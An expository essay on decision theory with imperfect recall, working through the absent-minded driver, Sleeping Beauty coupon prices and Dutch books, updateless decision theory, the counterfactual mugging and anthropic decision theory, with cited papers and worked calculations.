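Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man who sits in a bar and plans his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell which one it is because he will not remember whether he has already passed one, so he needs a single rule for both.

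Suppose first that he cannot choose at random. Always leaving the highway gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so in the bar he decides to continue. When he comes to an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is better than 1. But if he assumes that he leaves at every exit, he must be at the first one, because he would never reach the second. At the first exit he should continue, which brings him back to his original plan.

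He does better if he can randomise. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3 on average.

Now he comes to an exit. A driver who follows this plan reaches the first exit on every drive and the second on two drives out of three, so three of every five exits he comes to are first exits. His credence that this is the first one should be 3/5. If he reconsiders p and assumes that the new value will apply at every exit from here on, he values it at

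3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest when p is 1/3. He expects 1.8 from switching to 1/3 and only 1.6 from keeping to 2/3, although a driver who uses 1/3 throughout averages just 1. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed since. Piccione and Rubinstein found that a driver who reconsiders in this way would keep to his plan only if p is 4/9. That plan has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan gives.

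One could object that the driver's credence should change with p, since the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p). A commenter under Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* tried this and got a value of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about 0.53. The commenter also explained that this is still wrong because the formula counts a drive past both exits twice, although it pays only once. Every drive that pays anything reaches both exits, so the numerator is double the value of the plan. Dividing by 1 + p, the average number of exits reached per drive, then makes continuing look worse than it is.

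### Changing one exit at a time

The case attracted so many replies that the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* devoted all of volume 20 to it, according to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*. In that volume, Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) argued that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency.

Their driver chooses only what to do at the exit in front of him. His behaviour at the other exit is outside his control, so he holds it fixed. Suppose he has a credence of 3/5 in being at the first exit and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he leaves now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he will face the second, where his plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1, or 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1. So he expects 3/5 × 2 +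 2/5 × 1 from continuing, which is also 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The match does not depend on these payoffs. If the driver raises p slightly at the first exit only, the change affects every drive, and continuing there instead of leaving gains 4 − 3p. If he raises p slightly at the second exit only, the change affects a fraction p of his drives and loses 3 on each. The combined rate of change is 4 − 3p − 3p, or 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the plan's value, 4p − 3p². A driver at an unidentified exit makes the same calculation, because his credence in each exit is proportional to how often he reaches it. When the slope is zero, as it is for the best plan, he must be indifferent between continuing and leaving.

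Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson, proved that any plan that is best in advance passes this test. They were unsure that this resolved the paradox. A driver might believe that his behaviour at the other exit is fixed, or that he would make the same decision there as he makes now. They found both assumptions somewhat appealing but considered neither universally valid.

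The test works only with the right credence. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule they call Z-consistency, which resembles the halfer's answer in Sleeping Beauty. The driver assigns a probability to each complete drive and divides it equally among the exits he reaches on it. Under the best plan, a third of drives end at the first exit and two-thirds reach both, so his credence in being at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan and always continue.

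The driver also needs a way to randomise. Wei Dai points out that without one, no choice passes the test. If he plans to continue, leaving once looks better. If he plans to leave, he must be at the first exit, where continuing once would get him home. His best plan is still to continue at both exits.

A person's probability can change without new information even if he makes no decisions. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show this in *The Forgetful Passenger*, which answers a suspicion someone might have about the driver's update, since he learns nothing he did not expect. Their passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, so at the start the chance that it will pass both is 1/4. When he finds himself at an exit and can't tell which, he has a credence of 2/3 that it is the first and 1/3 that it is the second. His probability that the car will pass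 both is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/3.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) prefers to avoid the problem by formulating the decision differently. Gilboa argues that an information set, meaning a set of situations the agent cannot tell apart, should not contain two decisions on the same path. One way to meet this requirement is to treat the driver at each exit as a separate agent. Each agent would then naturally hold the other's choice fixed, but this does not tell us whether two moments of one man's life are enough like two agents to be treated this way.

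### Four prices for one coupon

Sleeping Beauty shows how the credence and the theory of choice fit together. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer her a coupon that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The price, x, is the same at every waking, and she cares about how much money she has at the end. On heads she can buy one coupon, which will be worthless, and on tails she can buy two. On Sunday she would therefore plan to buy if her expected gain, 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x), is positive, which it is at any price below about 67 cents (x < 2/3).

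When she wakes, the most she will pay depends on her credence in tails and on whether she counts one purchase or two in the tails case.

| Pairing | Credence in tails | Purchases she counts on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |

A causal Beauty holds the other purchase fixed, so she pays up to her credence in tails. An evidential Beauty expects that if she buys this coupon, she will buy both on tails. With SSA, her calculation is the same as Sunday's. With SIA, her expected gain is 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x), which is positive for prices below 80 cents. She then counts the second waking twice, because it raises her credence in tails and also doubles what she expects to win on tails, whereas a causal Beauty who uses SSA does not count it at all.

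Both errors cost money. The causal halfer refuses to buy at 60 cents, although buying whenever she wakes would gain Beauty an average of 10 cents per experiment. The evidential thirder buys at 75 cents and loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment.

Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), finds the second error in an even simpler choice. Beauty picks Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 5 on heads, Right pays 2 at each waking on tails, and both pay nothing otherwise. In advance, Left is worth 5/2 and Right is worth 2. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or 5/3, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or 8/3, so she picks Right. She counts the extra waking twice, once in the 2/3 probability of tails and again in doubling the payoff of 2.

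### Bets that lose money either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee her a loss. Philosophers have used such sets to test Beauty's credence. In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein described something close to a Dutch book in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she gives each result a credence of 1/2 and considers only the bet in front of her, she always accepts, so she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time.

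That is a bad bet on average, but not a sure loss. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock produced a sure loss by adding another bet, placed on Sunday. Rachael Briggs restated his example in 2010 and constructed a second one against evidential thirders. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, sets out both examples with a bonus on each bet. With a ten-cent bonus, the stakes are as follows.

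| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock, on Sunday | −$14.80 | +$15.10 |
| Hitchcock, at each waking | +$10.10 | −$9.90 |
| Briggs, on Sunday | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Briggs, at each waking | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |

Anyone who takes both of Hitchcock's bets whenever they are offered loses $4.70 however the coin lands, and the same is true of Briggs's bets. The Sunday bets look slightly favourable to everyone. A causal halfer accepts Hitchcock's waking bet because she expects to gain ten cents from it. An evidential halfer refuses it because she knows that on tails she would lose $9.90 twice. An evidential thirder accepts Briggs's waking bet because she expects to gain about 17 cents, which is 1/3 × (−19.90) + 2/3 × 10.20. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer each refuse both waking bets.

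The two examples therefore count against two of the four pairings. They show nothing about a credence on its own, because a Beauty whose credence in heads is 1/2 need not be willing to bet at even odds, as the philosopher Frank Arntzenius pointed out. Joseph Halpern had supported a Dutch book against thirders in general, but Hitchcock objected that it relied on deceiving Beauty.

Zhang thinks the examples still support 1/2, because CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty. One of his reasons is that CDT suits choices whose important circumstances are already settled, whereas on Monday Beauty has not yet chosen for Tuesday. This reason is weak, because CDT evaluates an act by its effects, and once the researchers have erased Beauty's memory, buying on Monday has no effect on whether she buys on Tuesday.

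Another of his reasons is that a causal halfer who knew about Hitchcock's bets would refuse to take part in the experiment. She expects to accept at any other waking, so she calculates that she will lose about $4.85 on average if she accepts now and $4.95 if she refuses. Refusing to take part would save her money, but she would do it because she doesn't trust the choices she would make when she wakes. That distrust is a reason to change her decision rule, and Hitchcock's bets were meant to expose this fault in the rule.

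Zhang's positive case for the evidential halfer is better. Imagine a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Over many rounds, a third of the winnings come from heads, but it would be a mistake to conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. Zhang believes that those who count wakings make this mistake when they treat the extra waking on tails as if it made tails more likely. A halfer can instead count the second waking as part of the stakes. This gives the right price for the coupon, but so does the causal thirder's method, so we cannot use the betting results to decide which of the two Beauties has the correct credence.

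Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to a different assumption in these arguments, that Beauty accepts any bet with a positive expected payoff in money, whatever share of her wealth it puts at risk. Suppose she can bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds, on Sunday and at each waking. To maximise her expected wealth, she should always bet everything on tails. She would end up with eight times her starting wealth on tails and nothing on heads, an average of four times. If she repeats the experiment with this strategy, she will eventually go bankrupt.

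The alternative is the Kelly criterion, which tells a gambler to maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, or equivalently the expected logarithm of the amount by which each bet multiplies it. Beauty then bets nothing on Sunday. If she bets a fraction b on tails at each waking, her expected logarithm per experiment is

1/2 × log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + b).

For a thirder considering one waking, it is 1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b). The second expression is two-thirds of the first, so both are highest at the same value of b, which is 1/3. Over one heads experiment and one tails experiment, Beauty's wealth grows by a factor of 2/3 × (4/3)², or about 1.19.

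Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate is safe from Dutch books, and that a halfer is not. In his example, the halfer is offered a bet on Sunday that doubles her wealth on tails and reduces it by slightly over a third on heads. At each waking she is offered another bet, which increases her wealth by half on heads and reduces it by slightly under a third on tails. Each bet looks favourable to her, but together they reduce her wealth slightly on heads and by about a ninth on tails.

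This halfer, too, assesses each waking's bet by itself. An evidential halfer would count the loss on tails twice, so her test for accepting a bet at a waking would be the same as the thirder's. She too would bet a third of her wealth, whereas an evidential thirder would bet three-fifths. The Kelly argument removes a questionable assumption about money, but the same two pairings still succeed.

### Which pairings always allow the best plan

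Oesterheld and Conitzer asked which ways of forming credences and choosing are always compatible with the ex ante best policy. Two pairings of a way of forming credences with a way of choosing are compatible with it in every single-agent problem with imperfect recall, where the agent forgets something she once knew or did. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues define an equilibrium for each pairing in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

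The first pairing is CDT with generalised thirding, which applies the SIA rule to any such problem. The agent's credence in each situation she cannot rule out is proportional to how often her policy leads her there. A policy is an equilibrium if she would not gain by changing her act on this one occasion while following the policy on all the others, including occasions that feel exactly the same. Every policy that is best ex ante meets this condition, for the reason already given for the driver.

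The second pairing is EDT with generalised double halving. The agent rules out every complete history in which nobody ever has her present evidence, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, and divides each history's probability equally among the moments in it that match her evidence. This is SSA with the minimal reference class. A policy is an equilibrium if she would not gain by changing what she does every time she has this evidence, while keeping to the policy otherwise. The ex ante best policy is always an equilibrium, because what she does on seeing this evidence cannot affect whether she comes to see it. Her choice therefore makes no difference in the histories she has ruled out, so improving her prospects among the remaining histories improves the policy as a whole.

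This rule is called "double halving" because Beauty's credence in tails is 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. The second credence affects how she bets. Suppose the researchers tell her when it is Monday and, only on that day, offer her a coupon that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. They offer it once however the coin lands, so on Sunday she would plan to pay up to 50 cents. A double halfer will pay that on Monday. A halfer who follows David Lewis will pay only up to 33 cents, because her credence in tails is by then 1/3. Zhang defends Lewis's credences and rejects double halving, so his halfer avoids both Dutch books but departs from the Sunday plan in this case.

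A similar problem arises when the wakings differ trivially. In an example from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, a friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday. If the result is odd, he shows her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, he reverses the order. On heads she sees only Monday's paper. When she sees red, a double halfer rules out heads with an even roll. Three equally probable combinations of coin and die remain, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3, as it also does if she sees blue. A halfer who counts all of Beauty's wakings in the reference class stays at 1/2. If each colour has its own rule, this halfer pays 50 cents for the coupon, although the best plan is still to pay up to 67. Conitzer describes another case with two distinguishable kinds of waking in which an evidential halfer misses the best plan.

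The double halfer gets the price right if she treats her choice on seeing red as evidence only about what she does on seeing red. On tails she sees red once, so she counts one purchase, and with a credence of 2/3 in tails she pays up to 67 cents. But the colour of the paper has no bearing on whether to buy. If she reasons the same way about both colours, her purchase now is excellent evidence that she also buys on seeing blue. She should then count two purchases on tails, which raises the most she will pay to 80 cents. The equilibrium that Tewolde and colleagues define avoids this because it holds her behaviour on other evidence fixed, but an evidential agent cannot do that merely for convenience. A causal thirder pays up to 67 cents whatever she believes about her other wakings. This is an advantage of CDT with SIA that was not visible with the original coupon.

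Jessica Taylor proved a related result for what she calls memoryless Cartesian environments, which move from state to state while the agent chooses each act from its current observation alone. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that is best by the prior. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows that such an agent always acts as CDT with SIA permits. The reverse does not hold, since CDT with SIA also permits worse policies.

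Her setting covers many familiar problems, and can include Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Neal and several others have suggested that a causal agent in front of the two boxes should wonder whether she is the simulation. Suppose there is one simulation, so her credence in being it is 1/2, and she cares only about what the real agent wins. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million dollars. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, and she can conclude this without claiming to influence the past. The argument fails if the predictor relies on a questionnaire, or if the simulated agent wants money for herself.

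### A rule that permits the best plan without selecting it

The paperclip bet shows why it isn't enough for a rule to permit the best policy. Like the deciders, a copy who updates to 90% and counts only the effect of her own answer does best to match the others, because disagreement destroys five paperclips. If she expects them to accept, accepting is worth +0.6 paperclips and refusing −5. If she expects them to refuse, refusing is worth 0 and accepting −5. Both "all accept" and "all refuse" are therefore stable, although in advance the first is worth −1 and the second 0.

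So the rule allows her to follow the plan but cannot by itself lead her to it. If she is unsure whether the others will all accept or all refuse, she should accept if she thinks the chance that they all accept is more than about 47%. Copies who cannot communicate and have no agreement to remember would need some other reason to expect one answer. They might look for the stable outcome that is better for everyone, but they have to use the prior to compare the two outcomes. If they use the credence they have after waking, "all accept" scores 0.6 against 0, and they choose the worse policy.

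The same thing can happen with a single driver. If he gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel, he should continue past both exits. But if his habit is to leave at every exit, he knows that he is at the first one. He expects that if he continued now, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he keeps leaving and gets 1 each time. He is right about what would follow from breaking his habit once, but he never considers changing the habit itself, which may be a mistake.

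*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes this kind of causal calculation as a first-order approximation, which can give unreasonable values for policies far from the current one. With the original payoffs, a driver who always leaves would gain 4 by continuing once, because he would get home. He would be wrong to expect 4 from always continuing, since that policy would give him only 1.

An evidential driver does better here because he compares always leaving with always continuing and chooses to continue. Under EDT with double halving, an agent also refuses the paperclip bet, but only because it keeps a 50% credence after drawing a green marble, which hardly anyone would do.

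Evidential agents can also keep to a worse plan when a good plan requires different acts on different evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two successive choices, in which the agent forgets the first before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times. But if he expects to go left at one choice, he does best to go left at the other, so he has no reason to depart from a plan of going left twice. EDT with double halving does not rule out that plan, because it lets him vary only one choice at a time.

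There is no quick general remedy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that every game of imperfect recall has at least one causal equilibrium, even with several players, so an agent always has a stable option. Finding a good equilibrium is harder. Tewolde and colleagues show that a single causal agent's equilibria are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of a utility-maximisation problem. These points meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so they can include merely local peaks and other stationary points. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, as is finding any equilibrium for EDT with double halving. No known method solves all NP-hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

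Wei Dai asks why the driver should not just carry out the plan he made in the bar, either by remembering it or by working it out again at each exit. That would always pick the best plan, and he would not need a credence about which exit he was at. Defenders of the causal thirder can reply that their rule explains why each act is reasonable given what the agent believes at the time. But someone who wants to be sure of the best policy still has to compare whole policies at some point.

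### Dividing responsibility

Bostrom's suggestion to Yudkowsky keeps the updated credence and lets each copy consider the joint result, but credits her with only part of it. In the paperclip bet, each copy in a green room is responsible for 1/18 of the one paperclip created on heads and for 1/2 of the three destroyed on tails. A copy with a credence of 90% in heads then values acceptance at

0.9 × 1/18 × 1 − 0.1 × 1/2 × 3 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1 paperclips,

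so she refuses. The figure has the same sign as the plan's value of −1 and is a tenth of its size. In the joint bet for money, the same shares turn the expected gain of $5.60 into an expected loss of $2, again a tenth of the plan's loss of $20.

Division gives the right ranking because the update multiplied the weight of each possible world by the number of copies in green rooms, and the shares divide by the same number, so heads and tails return to their original equal weights. Division also corrects the evidential thirder's price for the coupon. She now counts only half of the two purchases on tails, so the most she will pay falls from 80 cents to 67. In the paperclip bet, division singles out refusal because each copy evaluates what all the copies do together. The causal rule could not single out refusal.

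But the shares are hard to justify as effects. If the other seventeen copies accept on heads, a copy who refuses forfeits the paperclip and destroys five more, and no particular eighteenth of that loss is attributable to her. A paperclip maximiser also has no reason to care how much credit she gets. She wants more paperclips, and by her own credence, joint acceptance creates 0.6 of one on average. To refuse, she has to weight the outcomes by shares that represent nothing she values. If she does so only to make her choice agree with the plan, she could leave out both the update and the shares and still rank the two answers the same way.

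## Choosing a policy before any observation

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that is best according to its prior. It never revises the probabilities of possible worlds based on its own situation, and uses its observations only to look up the action its policy assigns to them. UDT also does without the division of responsibility.

### Choosing the output of a program

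Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and a string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must output a decision, Y. It can't find Y just by running S, because the question is what S should be.

Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will then receive Y. So will any program with a logically equivalent subroutine, meaning one that always gives the same output as S for the same input. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, perhaps in several places. If eighteen copies of an agent wake in green rooms, the universe program runs S on the same input eighteen times and gets the same answer each time. The agent doesn't need to know which copy it is to choose this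 answer.

The agent usually doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to, so it starts with a list of candidates and preferences about how each of them should run. If it cares about each program's run independently of the others, these preferences amount to a probability for each program and a utility for each possible run. The probabilities are its prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule compactly. Let E be a combination of runs, one for each program, and U(E) its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would run in this way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is then

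Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every E,

and the algorithm returns the Y with the highest total. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it should work.

The agent never sets a program's probability to zero and rescales the rest. A program that doesn't depend on what S returns on X runs the same way whatever the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The paperclip bet has two candidate programs, one for each value of the digit, and each has a prior of 1/2. Both run S on the input "green". Returning "accept" loses an average of one paperclip, and returning "refuse" loses none. The agent refuses without using a credence of 90% and without guessing what the other copies will do, because a single output determines what they all do.

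Dai uses an urn of five red balls and five white ones to show how an agent that never updates can still learn. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability for red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent's input is the list of colours so far. Its answer to the input "red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and across those orders the best answer is 4/9, the proportion of red among the nine remaining balls. After two reds it is 3/8. A Bayesian would give the same numbers, but the updateless agent finds them by choosing the responses that score best over all the possible orders, including those that its input rules out.

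### From single outputs to whole maps

In the 2009 version, now called UDT1.0, the agent chooses only the output for the input it has received. Dai noticed in 2010 that this was not enough. Suppose a machine copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each copy picks A or B without communicating with the other. They get $10 each if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same.

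Copy 1 needs to know what returning A on input "1" implies about the output on input "2". If it implies A, then by symmetry returning B would imply B, and the copies would get nothing whatever they did. If it implies B, then A and B both appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A, in which case they get nothing. So the agent can't solve this problem by considering only how its outputs are linked.

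Dai's correction, UDT1.1, is to choose a map from inputs to outputs before looking at the input. Of the four possible maps here, the two that give the copies different letters are worth $10 to each copy, and the two that give them the same letter are worth nothing. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie between the two better maps in the same way and choose the same one. Each copy then outputs the letter that the map assigns to its own number. In McAllister's notation, the agent picks the map f with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) × U(E) and returns f(X), where X is its input. Since the choice of f doesn't depend on X, the agent could do the calculation once and remember only the result.

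*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example in which UDT1.0 can earn less than it could have. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red button or a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. Suppose its prior treats the two presses as independent and gives probability q to the other press being red. Red is then worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q), so the agent prefers red whenever q is above 2/3. An evidential double halfer can end up pressing red for the same reason. If the experimenter didn't say which request was which, the two inputs would be identical and even UDT1.0 would press green.

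Comparing whole maps takes a lot of computation, since two possible outputs and thirty possible inputs already give more than a billion maps. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent this way, so UDT1.1 is more useful as a standard for judging other procedures than as a procedure to run.

### The counterfactual mugging

An updateless agent gives weight to worlds that it knows are not its own, and this can leave it worse off in the world it is in. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the standard example. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have given it $100 on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

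A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950, under the prior, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is not very reliable, as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

But the agent knows that it will lose $100 and get nothing back. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. Paying has no good effects, and it isn't good news to an agent that already knows the coin landed tails. In Newcomb's problem, the agent that takes only the closed box leaves with more money than the agent that takes both, but here the agent that follows UDT leaves with less than the agents that refuse.

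Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you couldn't have committed to paying beforehand. You will never meet Omega again, so Yudkowsky's argument that you should pay if such offers recur, because this makes you more likely to win $10,000 next time, doesn't apply. A causal agent could accept that argument too. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so hardly any other version of you gets the money.

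In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on the other result. Always paying earns a certain $9,900, and always refusing earns nothing. An evidential agent can pay here without being updateless, because her payment is good evidence that she would also have paid on the other result. The variant counts against CDT, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay in Nesov's original.

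How strange the payment seems depends partly on which worlds one believes exist. Dai suggests that decision theory should by default allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If the hypothesis is true, somebody does receive the $10,000, and paying resembles generously giving up $100 so that they get it. If only one world exists, the $100 benefits nobody. Dai adds that an agent could care directly about how these structures turn out, whether or not they exist physically.

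The green-room bet is a milder case of the same kind. The copy refuses for the sake of the tails world, which her observation makes improbable but doesn't rule out. After waking, she would give tails a credence of only 10%, and at that credence refusing forgoes an expected 0.6 paperclips.

### Why an updateless agent keeps its rule

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that follows UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, a condition they call policy fairness.

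A robot might be able to solder its own circuits to change how it acts later. For any policy that includes the soldering, there is another in which the robot only pretends to solder and later acts as the altered circuits would have made it. An observer couldn't tell the two policies apart, so by fairness they have the same expected utility. Since the robot compares every possible policy, including the one with the pretence, it can get everything the modification would achieve without modifying itself.

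The proof is short because a single calculation fixes the agent's response to every input, so the agent has no later decision to distrust. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for this reason. They want to show that an agent can trust its later self without knowing in advance what that self will do, since a realistic agent has to do more thinking in new situations.

UDT1.0 is closer to this, because the agent considers one response at a time, but the agent must be safe from traps like pressing red twice. Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. They concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Another of their proofs avoids the assumption but limits each modification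 to a single response. It also requires the agent to judge the value of a future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

Fairness fails if someone rewards a way of thinking, as the superintelligence does when it demands that the agent choose by alphabetical order. Even when fairness holds, the proof doesn't make the agent stable in Arbital's sense, because the agent would be just as willing to replace itself with a table of its best responses as to stay as it is.

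A more serious limit is that the agent judges the modification by its own prior and preferences. The theorem shows that an agent that is already updateless has no reason to change, which doesn't give other agents a reason to become updateless. A causal agent who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails may well want to rewrite her decision rule, but she would choose a rule that keeps the $100 today and pays only in games where Omega hasn't yet tossed the coin or made its prediction.

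*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) mentions a population in which a causal agent has no reason to become updateless. Most members are updateless, a few are causal, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. With the twins' buttons, for example, Give sends $3 to the other player and Keep pays $1 to whoever presses it. The updateless agents press Give because most of their partners reason as they do. The causal agents press Keep and make a dollar more on average. One reply to Dai was that an agent always benefits from being mistaken for one whose choices match other people's. That explains the causal agents' advantage but doesn't give them a reason to change.

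### Pricing the coupon without a credence

Armstrong applies the same approach to Sleeping Beauty and calls the result anthropic decision theory. He takes no position on what Beauty should believe when she wakes. He works out what she should do from the ordinary probabilities of the coin, her preferences, the fact that her copies decide alike, and three principles.

The principle of anthropic diachronic consistency is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty can therefore commit on Sunday to what she will do at both wakings.

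The principle of irrelevant outside details covers cases where nobody existed beforehand. Identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should make the same decisions however their situations came about. Armstrong imagines that Beauty has taken another drug that erases her memories of life before Monday, but not her preferences or her knowledge of the set-up. She would have no reason to buy those memories back for just long enough to make her decision.

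The copies reason alike, so one can't buy a coupon while the other turns down an identical offer. Their decisions are therefore joint. Under the principle of irrelevant inside details, agents should decide alike in any two situations that have the same set-up, allow the same joint decisions and give each agent the same utility in every case. A causal decision theorist could object that this tacitly assumes EDT. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow the principle. He needs it only for selfish copies, which raise separate difficulties.

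Suppose Beauty can again pay x at each waking for a coupon that pays $1 on tails, but she cares only about a single cause and gives it any money she makes. On tails the cause gains from both purchases, so her earlier Sunday calculation still holds, and the best policy is to buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. By the consistency principle, she will pay up to that price when she wakes. The incubator case has no Sunday, but the principle of outside details lets Armstrong imagine an original Beauty from whom the machine made the one or two people. This original Beauty would choose the same limit.

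A total altruist, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, also pays up to 67 cents, because on tails two people gain 1 − x each. She would pay the same if she cared only about herself and her copies, all equally. Armstrong supposes that a machine without feelings sells the coupon and that the money comes from nowhere, since otherwise a consistent altruist would also have to count the seller's losses.

Suppose that Beauty cares about the average wellbeing of her copies. If both gain 1 − x on tails, the average gain is also 1 − x. Her policy is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x), or 1/2 − x, so she pays up to 50 cents. She and the total altruist agree about the coin and about what will happen on each result. They pay different prices only because the total altruist adds the two copies' gains, while she averages them.

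This also affects what the Dutch books show. On tails, Hitchcock's waking bet loses $9.90 twice. Someone who adds up her copies' money counts that as twice as bad as losing it once, but someone who averages it does not. Armstrong argues that Hitchcock and Briggs make implicit assumptions about how much the copies value one another, and that their conclusions hold only for agents who fit those assumptions.

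If Beauty's average also includes k people outside the experiment, it covers 1 + k people on heads and 2 + k on tails. Buying is worthwhile if 2(1 − x)/(2 + k) exceeds x/(1 + k), so the most she will pay is (2 + 2k)/(4 + 3k).

| Outsiders in the average | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents |
| 1 | 57 cents |
| 10 | 65 cents |
| 100 | 66 cents |

As the number of outsiders grows, the price approaches the total altruist's 67 cents. With ten outsiders it is 11/17 of a dollar. A Beauty who follows SSA and includes ten outsiders in her reference class also has a credence of 11/17 in tails. The price in dollars equals the credence for any number of outsiders, because in both calculations she divides by the number of people in each world.

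One objection to SSA is that nothing in the world determines who belongs in the reference class. An averaging altruist must similarly decide whose wellbeing to average, and Armstrong points out that average utilitarianism already faced this difficulty. The problem is just as odd in this form, because strangers whom the bet doesn't affect still change how much she will pay for a coupon.

### Beliefs turned into values

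The rival rules for credence reappear as rival preferences. An agent that counts every copy's gain bets like a follower of SIA, and an agent that divides the total gain by the population bets like a follower of SSA. This is progress only if it is easier to say what an agent should value than what it should believe. In 2023, Dai listed as an open problem whether approaches to anthropic reasoning really are preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from.

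Several other problems on his list also concern UDT's assumptions. An updateless agent has preferences about whole programs, which leaves no room for caring about "me", as people seem to. The theory assumes that the agent can read its own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should work out whose decisions vary with their own. There is also no agreed way to define what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't in fact return.

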